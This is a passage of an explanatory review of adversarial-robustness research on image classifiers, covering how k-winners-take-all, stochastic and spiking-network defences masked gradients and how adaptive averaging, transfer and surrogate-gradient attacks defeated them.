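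Training becomes slow when γ is small. The remedy was to train at γ = 0.2 for 50 passes through the data, then lower γ by 0.005 every two passes until it reached 0.1.

### Larger jumps or more frequent ones

Choosing γ involves a trade-off. The size of a jump depends on x*, the k-th largest value in the layer, so keeping fewer units makes the jumps larger. If a large layer's values follow a standard normal distribution, x* is about 1.28 at γ = 0.1, about 0.84 at γ = 0.2, and about zero at γ = 0.5, where k-WTA would behave much like ReLU. But γ is also in the denominator of Theorem 1's condition, so for a layer of a given width, a smaller γ weakens the guarantee on how close together the jumps are. Xiao and colleagues take this to mean that attackers will see more usable gradients.

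Robust accuracy peaked at roughly γ = 0.1. Lowering γ to that point raised robust accuracy and only slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images, but lowering it further sharply reduced both. The researchers considered the peak consistent with their theory. It is, but the fall also has a simpler explanation. A network with too few active units classifies badly, and an image that it misclassifies without any attack can't count towards its robust accuracy.

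### The original results

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. Xiao and colleagues ran four gradient-based white-box attacks: 40-step PGD, PGD with momentum, and C&W and DeepFool, which both search for the smallest successful change. They also transferred attacks from a different network, VGG-19. The "strongest attack" column below gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

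| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | Strongest attack | Transfer from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 3.9% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% | 73.5% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

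(For the second row, the paper's own summary column gives 4.2%, but its momentum attack reached 3.9%.)

Results were similar in the other tests. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness, k-WTA at γ = 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 49.8% to 55.0%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, k-WTA raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 42.7% to 56.9% at a budget of 0.047. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 and no adversarial training, the k-WTA network had 62.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% for the ReLU network.

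Every figure in the "strongest attack" column is an upper bound that comes from following gradients, and k-WTA is designed to disrupt gradients, so the attacks may have missed many adversarial examples. If they had found most of them, such a consistent improvement from changing one function would be remarkable. The adversarially trained networks may also have learned to resist only the changes that a weak attack could find, as can happen with single-step adversarial training, because their training images came from eight-step PGD run on the k-WTA network itself.

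In one experiment, Xiao and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images. The accuracy of the ordinary ReLU network fell from 92.9% to 27.0%, while that of the k-WTA network with γ = 0.1 fell only from 89.3% to 50.9%. They suggest that the dense jumps act like noise during training, which prepares the network for noisy images. Masking can't explain the benefit, which looks real, because the test uses no gradients. But the benefit disappears with adversarial training, where the ReLU network reached 73.9% and the k-WTA network 69.8%. Tolerance of random noise is also a much weaker property than robustness to deliberately chosen changes, as Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013.

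### Attacks from other networks

Athalye and colleagues had warned that a network's gradients may be masked if attacks with less access to it do better than white-box attacks. To check for this, Xiao and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one network and tried them on another. They considered transfer between two independently trained copies of the same network the strongest version of this test.

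| Target | Attack computed on ordinary ReLU | Attack computed on ordinary k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 4.8% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 61.2% | 71.2% |

When adversarial examples made for one ordinarily trained k-WTA network were used against another copy, the second copy kept 71.2% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for ReLU networks. With adversarially trained copies, accuracy was 67.2% for k-WTA and 61.6% for ReLU. White-box attacks on the k-WTA networks reduced accuracy more than these transfer attacks did, so the warning sign was absent. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the adversarial examples of k-WTA networks tend to be "disjoint" from those of ReLU networks.

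In the top right cell, adversarial examples made on a k-WTA network left an undefended ReLU network with 75.5% accuracy, although white-box PGD reduces that ReLU network to 0.0%. The two networks may indeed have different weaknesses, or the k-WTA network's gradients may have been so poor that PGD never produced strong adversarial examples to transfer. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and if the second is correct, the 71.2% figure is not evidence of robustness.

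The attack from ReLU to k-WTA, at 61.2%, doesn't have this defect, since its source network has useful gradients. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer works well only between very similar networks, and even networks with the same architecture can be quite different internally. They estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such tests can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below roughly 50%, and the claims for k-WTA were 13.1% and 50.7%.

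Two further results in the 2019 version of the paper deserve more weight than they got. In one, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with k-WTA kept 66.2% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 58.3% under a transfer attack. Someone with full access to the network could also have run the transfer attack, so PGD had missed adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues noticed this and considered it an exception. The conference version reports that they had not observed the behaviour in k-WTA networks.

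The other result came from Boundary Attack++, a decision-based attack, which uses only the label that the network returns. Under this attack, an ordinary k-WTA network kept 66.2% accuracy and an ordinary ReLU network kept 19.7%. Xiao and colleagues allowed the attack 1,000 evaluations of the network, fewer than the 3,072 extra evaluations needed to estimate one full gradient by finite differences. PGD reduces the accuracy of the same kind of ReLU network to nearly zero, so Boundary Attack++ stopped too early even there. According to Tramèr and colleagues, decision-based attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge.

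*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against attacks that don't use the target's gradients. It describes the original transfer test of k-WTA as weak and not adaptive. It includes k-WTA partly because, if the defence had succeeded, it would have been the first to resist both white-box and black-box attacks through gradient masking.

### The reply to the masking objection

Xiao and colleagues anticipated comparisons between k-WTA and the defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken. They argued that k-WTA has no smooth approximation of the kind BPDA needs, because a slight change in the winners of an early layer can completely reorganise the winners of later layers. Small errors in an approximation would therefore build up through the network.

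The earlier example partly supports this argument. A natural smooth substitute for k-WTA multiplies each value by a switch that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold for winning. If the switch has a width of 0.01, it lets through about half of the second and third units' values, which are only 0.001 apart, and the next layer receives 1.56 instead of 4.003. The next selection of winners then uses that wrong value. A narrower switch would be more accurate, but its slope would be close to zero almost everywhere, as with k-WTA itself.

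Still, the argument is only that a good smooth approximation would be hard to find, and its wording changed between versions. Xiao and colleagues called this "extremely hard, if not impossible" in 2019, but in the conference version they say only that they are "not aware of any". BPDA also isn't the only way around a jump. An attacker may not need an approximation that is accurate at every point if it gives a direction that is right on average.

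The undefined gradients in k-WTA still count as shattered gradients, because Athalye and colleagues defined the term to include gradients that don't exist.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case for k-WTA runs roughly as follows:

1. In a wide enough layer with random weights, any sizeable change of direction changes the winners. (Theorem)
2. Trained networks of ordinary size also have closely spaced jumps. (Measurement, from plots)
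3. Each swap shifts the next layer's input by (Wⱼ − Wᵢ)x*. (Proved, by a short calculation)
4. These shifts are large enough to make gradients a poor guide within the attacker's budget. (Measurement)
5. Nobody can build a smooth stand-in that supplies better gradients. (Assumption)
6. Gradient attacks are the strongest attacks available. (Assumption)
7. The gradient attacks that were run fooled k-WTA networks less often than ReLU networks. (Measurement)
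8. Therefore k-WTA networks are more robust. (Conclusion)

Theorem 2 isn't on the list because it supports a separate claim, that the network is trainable. None of the first four premises mentions a label. They explain why a particular kind of search should fail, and premise 7 confirms that it often did. Inferring from this failure that the network is robust depends on premises 5 and 6.

The argument depends most on premise 6, which Tramèr and colleagues identify as the paper's implicit assumption. It seemed safe because, for an ordinary network, one gradient gives the effect of all 3,072 pixel values and takes about as much computation as a few evaluations, while an attacker without gradients learns only one set of scores, or one label, at a time. Xiao and colleagues also argue that black-box attacks are generally much harder because the attacker lacks information about the network.

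That last point is true only of attackers. Someone with full access can do everything that someone with less access can, so a white-box attacker is always at least as strong as a black-box one. But PGD is only one of the methods a white-box attacker can use, and it may be weaker than a method that only queries the network. PGD usually wins because the gradient is usually a good guide over the whole budget, but if premises 2 to 4 hold, it isn't a good guide in a k-WTA network. So the better those premises hold, the less reason there is to believe premise 6.

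## Adaptive attacks and the defeat of k-winners-take-all

An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. The case for k-WTA rested on two assumptions, that nobody could build a smooth stand-in for the network and that gradient attacks were the strongest available. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that targeted both assumptions and reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained k-WTA network from about 50% to 0.16%.

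### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attacker works out which assumption of the standard attack the defence breaks, then replaces the part of the attack that depends on that assumption. Running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 makes it stronger but not adaptive, because the attacker still assumes the gradient is a useful guide.

Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence isn't enough either, though Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluators did this. One example is The Odds are Odd, a defence that tries to detect altered images. It adds random noise to an image many times and rejects the image if the noise sharply reduces the predicted label's lead over another label. Its inventors tested it with PGD and EOT, the averaging method that had broken earlier random defences, and few attacks succeeded. EOT made the wrong label stable under noise, but PGD still gave that label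 an abnormally large lead, which the noise reduced enough to trigger the detector.

In the adaptive version, the attackers matched the scores of an ordinary image from another class instead of making the wrong label's score as high as possible. The defence had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it detected only 10% to 17% of these attacks, depending on its settings. When the attackers also applied EOT, the defence detected none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

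### Thirteen published defences

Hardly any inventors of defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether defences had become more robust, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and published every result. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what had been claimed. They contacted the inventors before publication. One group didn't reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

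Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques in their attacks, whereas Athalye and colleagues had needed new ones to break the defences of 2018. The attacks were also simpler than those the defences' inventors had tried. Most were close to ordinary gradient descent on a better-chosen loss, and the attackers added complexity only when the simple version failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that evaluators had the right tools but were using them badly, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They argued that a strong adaptive evaluation is needed to show that the idea behind a defence helps, but did not claim that the ideas behind these defences are worthless.

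### The attack on k-WTA, step by step

Tramèr and colleagues chose k-WTA because it was an extreme case of deliberate gradient masking. Researchers generally regarded masking as a fundamental flaw, so k-WTA would have overturned that view if it had withstood attack.

Some weaknesses in the original results were visible before anyone ran a new attack. Xiao and colleagues had used only 20 to 40 steps per attack and had not repeated the attacks from new starting points, although doing so can often lower accuracy by ten points or more. Two of their attacks, C&W and DeepFool, minimise the overall size of a change, not the largest change to any one pixel. They should therefore do much worse than PGD under a per-pixel limit, but the results were sometimes close. For the adversarially trained network with γ = 0.2, accuracy was 52.7% under C&W and 48.4% under PGD.

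The attackers first ran PGD on the released ResNet-18 networks with γ = 0.1, using 400 steps and a budget of 8/255. The loss fluctuated without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They then examined the loss near a test image by moving away from the image in a random direction and plotting the correct label's lead over the runner-up. Within a change of 0.1%, the lead repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level. Xiao and colleagues' PGD moved each pixel by 0.003 per step, or 0.3% of the brightness range. One step was therefore about three times as long as the whole plot, and would usually land on a different plateau from the one whose gradient it had followed.

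This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. At each step, the final attack combined information from 20,000 random points around the current image. The noise on each pixel value had a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the budget. (Many of these points lie outside the budget, which doesn't matter, because the attacker only uses them to choose a direction.) The attack ran for 100 steps:

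| k-WTA network | Strongest original white-box attack | Transfer from an independent copy | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 71.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.7% | 67.2% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues quote the original claim for the second network as 50.0%, but the table in the defence paper gives 50.7%. Nothing depends on the difference.)

A failed transfer attack can be weak evidence of robustness. In the transfer column, accuracy stayed about 70 points above the true figure, even though the attack was transferred between copies of the same network. Transfer attacks can be strong when the attacker turns the target into a nearly identical network that is easier to attack, which is one way to think of BPDA, but a second k-WTA network is no easier to attack than the first. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise for the reader to find out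 whether adversarial examples made on a less sparse k-WTA network would transfer to a sparser one.

### Averages, slopes and jumps

Averaging works by replacing the jagged loss L with a smoothed one, which is the average loss over random points near x:

L_σ(x) = E[L(x + δ)]

Here δ is random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. L_σ is smooth even when L has jumps, because moving x slightly only slightly changes how many of the random points fall on each side of a jump. An attacker can estimate its gradient from loss values alone:

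∇L_σ(x) = E[ δ · (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) ] / (2σ²)

This is the method of finite differences, applied in random directions. If the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, the estimate shifts towards δ. Another approach is to compute the network's own gradient at each random point and average the results. The two approaches agree if the loss has no jumps. If it does, then for a single input

L_σ′(x) = E[L′(x + δ)] + Σᵢ Jᵢ · φ_σ(x − tᵢ)

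where Jᵢ is the height of the jump at tᵢ and φ_σ is the bell curve of the noise. Averaged gradients give only the first term, while finite differences give both.

On the staircase floor(10x)/10, the first term is zero, so averaging 20,000 gradients gives a slope of zero. The staircase changes only at its jumps, and finite differences detect those changes if the noise is wide enough to reach them. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed slope is almost exactly 1 everywhere (if the staircase continues in both directions). With σ = 0.01, it is 0.54 at x = 0.42 and nearly zero at x = 0.45.

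It isn't clear from the paper which method broke k-WTA. The text proposes finite differences, but the printed formula averages gradients:

g(x) = (2/(σM)) · Σ [ ∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ) ], with M = 20,000

*Beware the Black-Box* interprets this formula as gradient averaging and says that nobody had followed up on the suggestion of a black-box attack. But the formula may well be a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues call their attack black-box elsewhere in the same section, and the formula divides by σ, which makes sense for finite differences but not for an average of gradients.

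The number of samples is also consistent with finite differences. For a roughly linear loss over 3,072 pixel values, 10,000 pairs of points make a typical pixel's estimated slope about √(10,000/3,072), or 1.8, times its sampling error, which is enough to get the sign right about 96% of the time. Averaging gradients should need far fewer samples, because each gradient gives the slope for every pixel.

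Gradient averaging could still work on k-WTA, because its pieces are tilted, unlike the flat steps of the staircase. In the earlier five-unit layer, the next layer's input fell from about 4 to −1 when the third unit, with a weight of −2, overtook the second, with a weight of 3. Suppose an attacker wants to cause that fall, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value:

| Estimated effect of raising | Second unit | Third unit |
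|---|---|---|
| Gradient without noise | 3 | 0 |
| Average of gradients | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Finite differences, average result | 15.6 | −15.1 |

With noise, each of the two units wins about half the time, so half the gradients include the third unit's weight of −2. The average gradient is much too small because it omits the jumps, but its signs are correct, and PGD uses only the signs. PGD therefore correctly lowers the second value and raises the third.

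The average gradient can have the wrong sign. If the third unit's weight were 2 instead of −2, the average gradient would be 1.0, suggesting that raising the unit's value increases the result. The true smoothed slope would be −1.8, because the third unit would be displacing one with a larger weight. Averaging gradients on a k-WTA network is therefore reasonable but can fail, while finite differences estimate the correct smoothed slope if there are enough samples.

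Both methods avoid the build-up of errors that Xiao and colleagues expected from a smooth approximation, because all 20,000 evaluations use the exact network and the smoothing happens only at the end.

### Worse than adversarial training alone

k-WTA had appeared to raise the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 43.6% to 50.7%, but the averaging attack reduced the second figure to 0.16%. If the ReLU figure is anywhere near the truth, adding k-WTA removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training had provided, and it also cost some accuracy on unaltered images.

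The ReLU figure is also an upper bound, so this comparison isn't a proof, but adversarially trained ReLU networks have held up well under later attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on another ResNet-18 with ReLU, trained with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, and it kept 43.21% accuracy at almost the same perturbation budget.

The most likely cause is that the training images came from PGD, an attack that k-WTA disrupts. The network learned to resist the images PGD found, but most of the dangerous ones never appeared in its training. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same problem in several other defences that were said to improve on adversarial training.

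The jumps may also create adversarial examples. An ordinary network might classify an image and everything near it correctly with high confidence, while a k-WTA network's scores fluctuate so much over the same area that some nearby point gets the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues raise this possibility after seeing PGD succeed by chance, though they don't test it separately.

### Other attacks on k-WTA

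Croce and Hein tested a different adversarially trained k-WTA network, a DenseNet-121, with attacks that were not designed for it:

| Attack on the DenseNet-121 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strongest attack in the original paper | 52.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts, best of three step sizes | 34.2% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 evaluations | 20.4% |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks combined | 18.5% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 evaluations, ten restarts (500 images) | 8.0% |

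More PGD steps and restarts were enough to reduce the claimed accuracy by 18 points. The best step size was twice the perturbation budget, and Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps is really an "informed random search". Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four components, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help. k-WTA was the only deterministic CIFAR-10 model in the study on which Square Attack did better than the other three components. One of those, the gradient-based FAB, did not change any of the k-WTA network's correct predictions. On the ReLU ResNet-18, Square Attack was the weakest of the four, leaving 53.32% accuracy.

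AutoAttack therefore refuted the original claim without any adaptation, which slightly weakens the case that every evaluation needs an attack designed by hand. But its 18.5% was far too high as an estimate of the network's robustness, since a longer run of one component gave 8.0%. The adaptive attack's 0.16% is for a different architecture, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures.

*Beware the Black-Box* tested attackers who couldn't see the network's weights. In its main experiment, the attacker had some of the original training images and attacked through a substitute trained on the target's own answers, as Papernot and colleagues had done. The targets were a ReLU network and a k-WTA network, both ResNet-56s without adversarial training. With PGD-style attacks that used momentum, their accuracy was:

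| Share of training images available | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

The paper describes k-WTA as about the same as no defence or slightly worse, and attributes the shortfall to its lower accuracy on unaltered images, which came from a difference in software. But that accuracy was only 5.3 points lower, which seems unlikely to explain gaps of around 25 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, the gap under the same attack was never more than six points in either direction, so the large CIFAR-10 deficit may not hold on other datasets.

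In a simpler test, the attacker trained the substitute on the correct labels, without querying the target. The k-WTA network kept 38.5% accuracy under this attack, and the undefended network kept 38.4%. Attacks from a substitute trained on the k-WTA network's own outputs were far more effective, so an evaluator who tries only the simpler transfer attack will overestimate the defence.

A tutorial, SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, lets anyone repeat the attack on an adversarially trained k-WTA ResNet-18, though it uses only five images, too few to measure robustness reliably. All five survived 100 steps of PGD when the attacker kept the last image, but only three survived when the attacker kept the best image found along the way. PGD had evidently found adversarial examples for the other two and then moved past them. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 300 random points per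 step, only one image survived.

The tutorial's text describes finite differences, but its code uses a component named after EOT, which suggests that the code averages gradients. If it does, the tutorial is some evidence that gradient averaging works on k-WTA in practice with far fewer than 20,000 samples.

### Is it worth making attacks more expensive?

The best reply on behalf of k-WTA is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. k-WTA did make finding adversarial examples take more computation. The PGD attack of Xiao and colleagues needed 40 gradients per image, while the averaging attack needed 20,000 evaluations at each of 100 steps, or two million per image.

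Two million evaluations take 200 seconds at 10,000 a second, a plausible rate for one modern graphics card. An attacker who had to alter thousands of images an hour, or who paid for each query to an online service, might give up.

But the full attack is unnecessary for most images. Square Attack's 5,000 evaluations would take half a second at the same rate, and they were enough to fool the DenseNet-121 on about three quarters of the images it had classified correctly. The substitute attack was also more successful against k-WTA than against an undefended model. And the original paper claimed robustness to an attacker with full access, with no limit on computing time.

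The defender would need much more extra computation than the attacker, because training the network to resist the averaging attack would mean running that attack on the training images. At 20,000 evaluations per step, the original schedule of eight attack steps per image and 80 passes through 50,000 images would require 640 billion evaluations, which would take the same graphics card about two years.

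## Other activation functions proposed as defences

k-WTA's jumps were deliberate, so its failure might have been peculiar to it. Researchers have also tried random pruning of activations, random competition between units, units that emit only 0 or 1, and limits on how sharply an activation function bends. Most of these rules make gradients less useful to an attacker. A limit on bending makes them more useful, and it has the most believable evidence of a real gain.

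### Random pruning

Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning in 2018. At each layer, the network keeps activations at random, with odds that depend on their size. It sets the others to zero and scales up the ones it keeps to compensate. (Dropout, a common training method, also switches units off at random, but it ignores their size and normally stops when training ends.) They hoped an attacker couldn't tailor an image to a network that changes on every run.

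Dhillon and colleagues tested the defence only with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which averages the gradient over many draws. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 1 across draws, with a standard deviation of 3. The gradient from a single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time, compared with about 15% for an average of ten draws.

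Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a division by numbers close to zero that had made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten out of ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10%. Pruning more or fewer activations made little difference.

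### Competition with a random winner

Stochastic local winner-takes-all networks arrange their units in small blocks, often pairs. One unit in each block passes its value on and the others output zero. In older networks of this kind, the largest value always won. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, choose the winner at random instead. If the units in a block have raw values h₁ to h_U, then

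P(unit i wins) = e^(hᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(hⱼ)

If the two units in a block have raw values of 2 and 1, they have a 73% and a 27% chance of being selected. The design was inspired by biology, where neighbouring neurons seem to compete in a similar way and can respond differently to the same stimulus. The structure guarantees that each block has at most one non-zero activation on every run.

The defence also dropped some of the network's connections at random. Without adversarial training, it kept 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 0.031, compared with 7.0% for a ReLU network. Panousis and colleagues suggest, as a point in the defence's favour, that the randomness leaves a gradient-based attacker "completely obstructed", but this also describes gradient masking.

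Their results on handwritten digits point the same way. These are the accuracies of one type of network under 500 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3:

| Activation | All connections kept | Connections dropped at random |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 8.2% | not reported |
| Largest value wins | 30.2% | 89.0% |
| Random winner | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Adding either source of randomness to the version in which the largest value wins raised accuracy to about 90%. Two such different changes are unlikely to remove the same errors, but both would make gradients noisy, and the evaluation didn't average gradients over random draws. Panousis and colleagues had copied their attacks from Verma and Swami's work on error-correcting codes, the defence whose accuracy later fell from 57% to below 5%.

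A follow-up addressed the most obvious gap. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, added adversarial training and ran AutoAttack, as well as two of its gradient attacks with 20 gradients averaged at each step. These are the CIFAR-10 results for their largest network at 8/255:

| Attack | ReLU | Random winner |
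|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41% | 92.26% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.78% | 84.30% |
| AutoAttack | not reported | 82.60% |
| Automatic-step PGD, averaged gradients | not reported | 82.55% |
| The same, with a loss based on score differences | not reported | 79.00% |

These figures would be extraordinary if they were roughly correct. The best of the 98 adversarially trained models that Bunzel gathered in 2026 reaches 75.28%, nearly four points below the random-winner network's lowest figure.

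The network's accuracy on unaltered images is another reason for doubt. Adversarial training usually lowers this accuracy, but the network scored almost seven points higher than its ReLU counterpart. The training attack may rarely have caused misclassifications, in which case adversarial training would have differed little from ordinary training and lowered accuracy only slightly. The new activation function could also be better.

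No one seems to have independently re-evaluated these networks. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) repeats the figures without adding a new attack, and it calls the networks "ours", so it does not appear to be independent.

### What averaging may have missed

Averaging gradients over random draws works exactly only if the odds of each draw don't depend on the image. In these networks they do, because the raw values set the odds. If ξ is the set of winners and q(ξ|x) is its probability on image x, the full gradient is

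∇ₓE[f(x, ξ)] = E[∇ₓf(x, ξ)] + E[f(x, ξ) · ∇ₓ log q(ξ|x)]

The first term is the average of the gradients. An attack that treats the winners as fixed leaves out the second term, which describes how a change in the image alters the odds of winning.

Suppose two competing units both have a raw value of 5, and the next layer gives them weights of 3 and 2. Raising the second unit's value increases what it contributes when it wins, but also makes it win more often over the first unit, which has the larger weight. The average gradient for the second unit is 1, but the true slope is −0.25, so an attacker using the average would push the value the wrong way.

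(The omission may not matter much in practice. The odds in stochastic activation pruning also depend on the image, and averaging ten gradients was enough there.)

The missing test is an attack that supplies both terms. Panousis and colleagues had already built most of this attack, because they trained their networks by replacing the random choice with a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through. An attacker could use this approximation for BPDA. The attacker should also increase the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, then check each altered image on many fresh draws. Finite differences of the average loss also include both terms and would provide a second check.

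Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that was most effective against k-WTA, is less reliable here because a random network's loss also changes by chance.

### Spiking networks and surrogate gradients

Engineers developed spiking networks mainly to save energy, and some researchers later proposed them as a route to robustness. Each unit keeps a running total, called its membrane potential, over several time steps. When the potential reaches a threshold V, the unit emits a spike and resets to zero:

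u[t] = τ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + weighted input at time t

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the potential, s is the output, and τ sets how much of the potential carries over. The structure guarantees that every output is 0 or 1 at every time step.

The output is a staircase with a single step, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. To train the network, engineers use a surrogate gradient, which is BPDA under another name. One common choice for the substitute slope is a triangle centred on the threshold:

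g(u) = max(0, γ − |u − V|) / γ²

The finished network doesn't contain the surrogate, so changing γ after training doesn't change any prediction. An attacker can therefore use any surrogate.

The choice matters because it decides which units the attack can influence. With a threshold of 1, these are the slopes for a unit close to spiking and a unit further away:

| Width γ | Potential 0.9 | Potential 0.4 |
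|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

A narrow triangle gives no weight to the unit further from the threshold, even though a modest change to the image might make that unit spike. Widening the triangle gives both units almost equal weight, despite one being much closer to the threshold.

*Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate gradients and found that the choice greatly affected how often attacks succeeded, although earlier work had found that it mattered little for training. Many evaluators have nonetheless attacked networks with the same surrogate used in training. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, warn that this can give a false sense of security. They attack with 19 versions of the backward pass and count the network as failing on an image if any version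 succeeds.

They tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, each with 90% of its weights removed. Two were spiking networks from the start of training, one with random connections and one with connections copied from an ordinary network. They made the third by converting that ordinary network, weights included, and then training it further. The attack is single-step FGSM at 8/255:

| Backward pass | Random connections | Copied connections | Converted network |
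|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Step treated as a straight line | 85.78% | 86.58% | 88.83% |
| Training surrogate | 38.79% | 38.30% | 54.81% |
| Best single surrogate | 34.29% | 33.61% | 50.40% |
| All 19 combined | 27.8% | 26.5% | 41.1% |

The ensemble of surrogates lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points more than the training surrogate did. The best single replacement accounted for only four or five of those points. The rest came from combining surrogates, because different ones succeeded on different images.

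FGSM is a weak attack, so even the accuracies in the bottom row overestimate robustness. A stronger version of PGD, using the same ensemble, reduced accuracy to 8.8%, 7.1% and 21.1%.

An attacker can also fit one surrogate to the network. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) starts from finite differences and arrives at a bell curve whose width σ is the standard deviation of the potentials:

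g(u) = e^(−(u − V)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

This is the slope of a step of height one smoothed with random noise. The final version shifts the curve's centre by half a standard deviation, because most units are below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD at 8/255 succeeded 28.23% of the time with the training surrogate and 62.16% of the time with the fitted one. If those rates cover only images that the network had classified correctly, robust accuracy fell from about 65% to 34%. The choice of surrogate made little difference on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, where PGD succeeded almost every time with either one.

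Knowing the training surrogate may not help an attacker. For one network trained with a narrow rectangular surrogate, FGSM succeeded 29.25% of the time when it used that surrogate, 65.35% with a standard alternative, and 79.85% with the fitted curve.

### Sparse gradients as a supposed defence

Some recent work attributes robustness to a lack of gradient information. Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report that a spiking network with no defence kept 40.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at 8/255. The best figure they quote for a published spiking defence is 22.71%. They attribute this robustness to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. But the true gradient of a spiking network is zero almost everywhere, so the sparsity they measured comes partly from the surrogate gradient used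 in its place. They attacked the network with FGSM and PGD, and describe no tests with other surrogates.

In their most interesting experiment, Luu and Luu replaced max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch of a layer, with average pooling. Max pooling also sends the gradient back only to that value. After the change, accuracy under PGD fell by seven to nine points, while accuracy on unaltered images rose by about two. Luu and Luu interpret this as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. However, the change altered both the network's predictions and the attacker's gradients, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop under attack. A better test would keep max pooling in the forward pass and use the gradient of average pooling in the backward pass. If accuracy under attack still fell, max pooling's own gradient had been keeping the attack from finding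 errors.

Luu and Luu raised the possibility of obfuscated gradients and checked that the gradients kept a stable size. This check doesn't rule out masking, because gradients can be large but unhelpful, as they were in the Inception network.

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has a more plausible mechanism. Its training method moves membrane potentials away from the threshold, which reduced the number of units near it by 40%. Units farther from the threshold should be harder to flip, so the method could make the network more robust. But most surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold, so the method also shrinks the gradient available to an attacker. The paper presents the sparser gradient as a further merit, although it could equally be a sign of gradient masking.

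*MPD-SGR* (2025) raises the same problem more directly because its training method penalises the surrogate gradient itself. In both cases, refitting the surrogate to the new potentials would help separate the two effects.

### Smooth activations with limited curvature

The second derivative σ″ of an activation function σ measures how sharply the function bends. ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so its curvature there is effectively infinite. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a family of smooth functions with adjustable curvature. One member is

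σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

Its largest second derivative is α/2, at x = 0. Raising α makes the function look more like ReLU.

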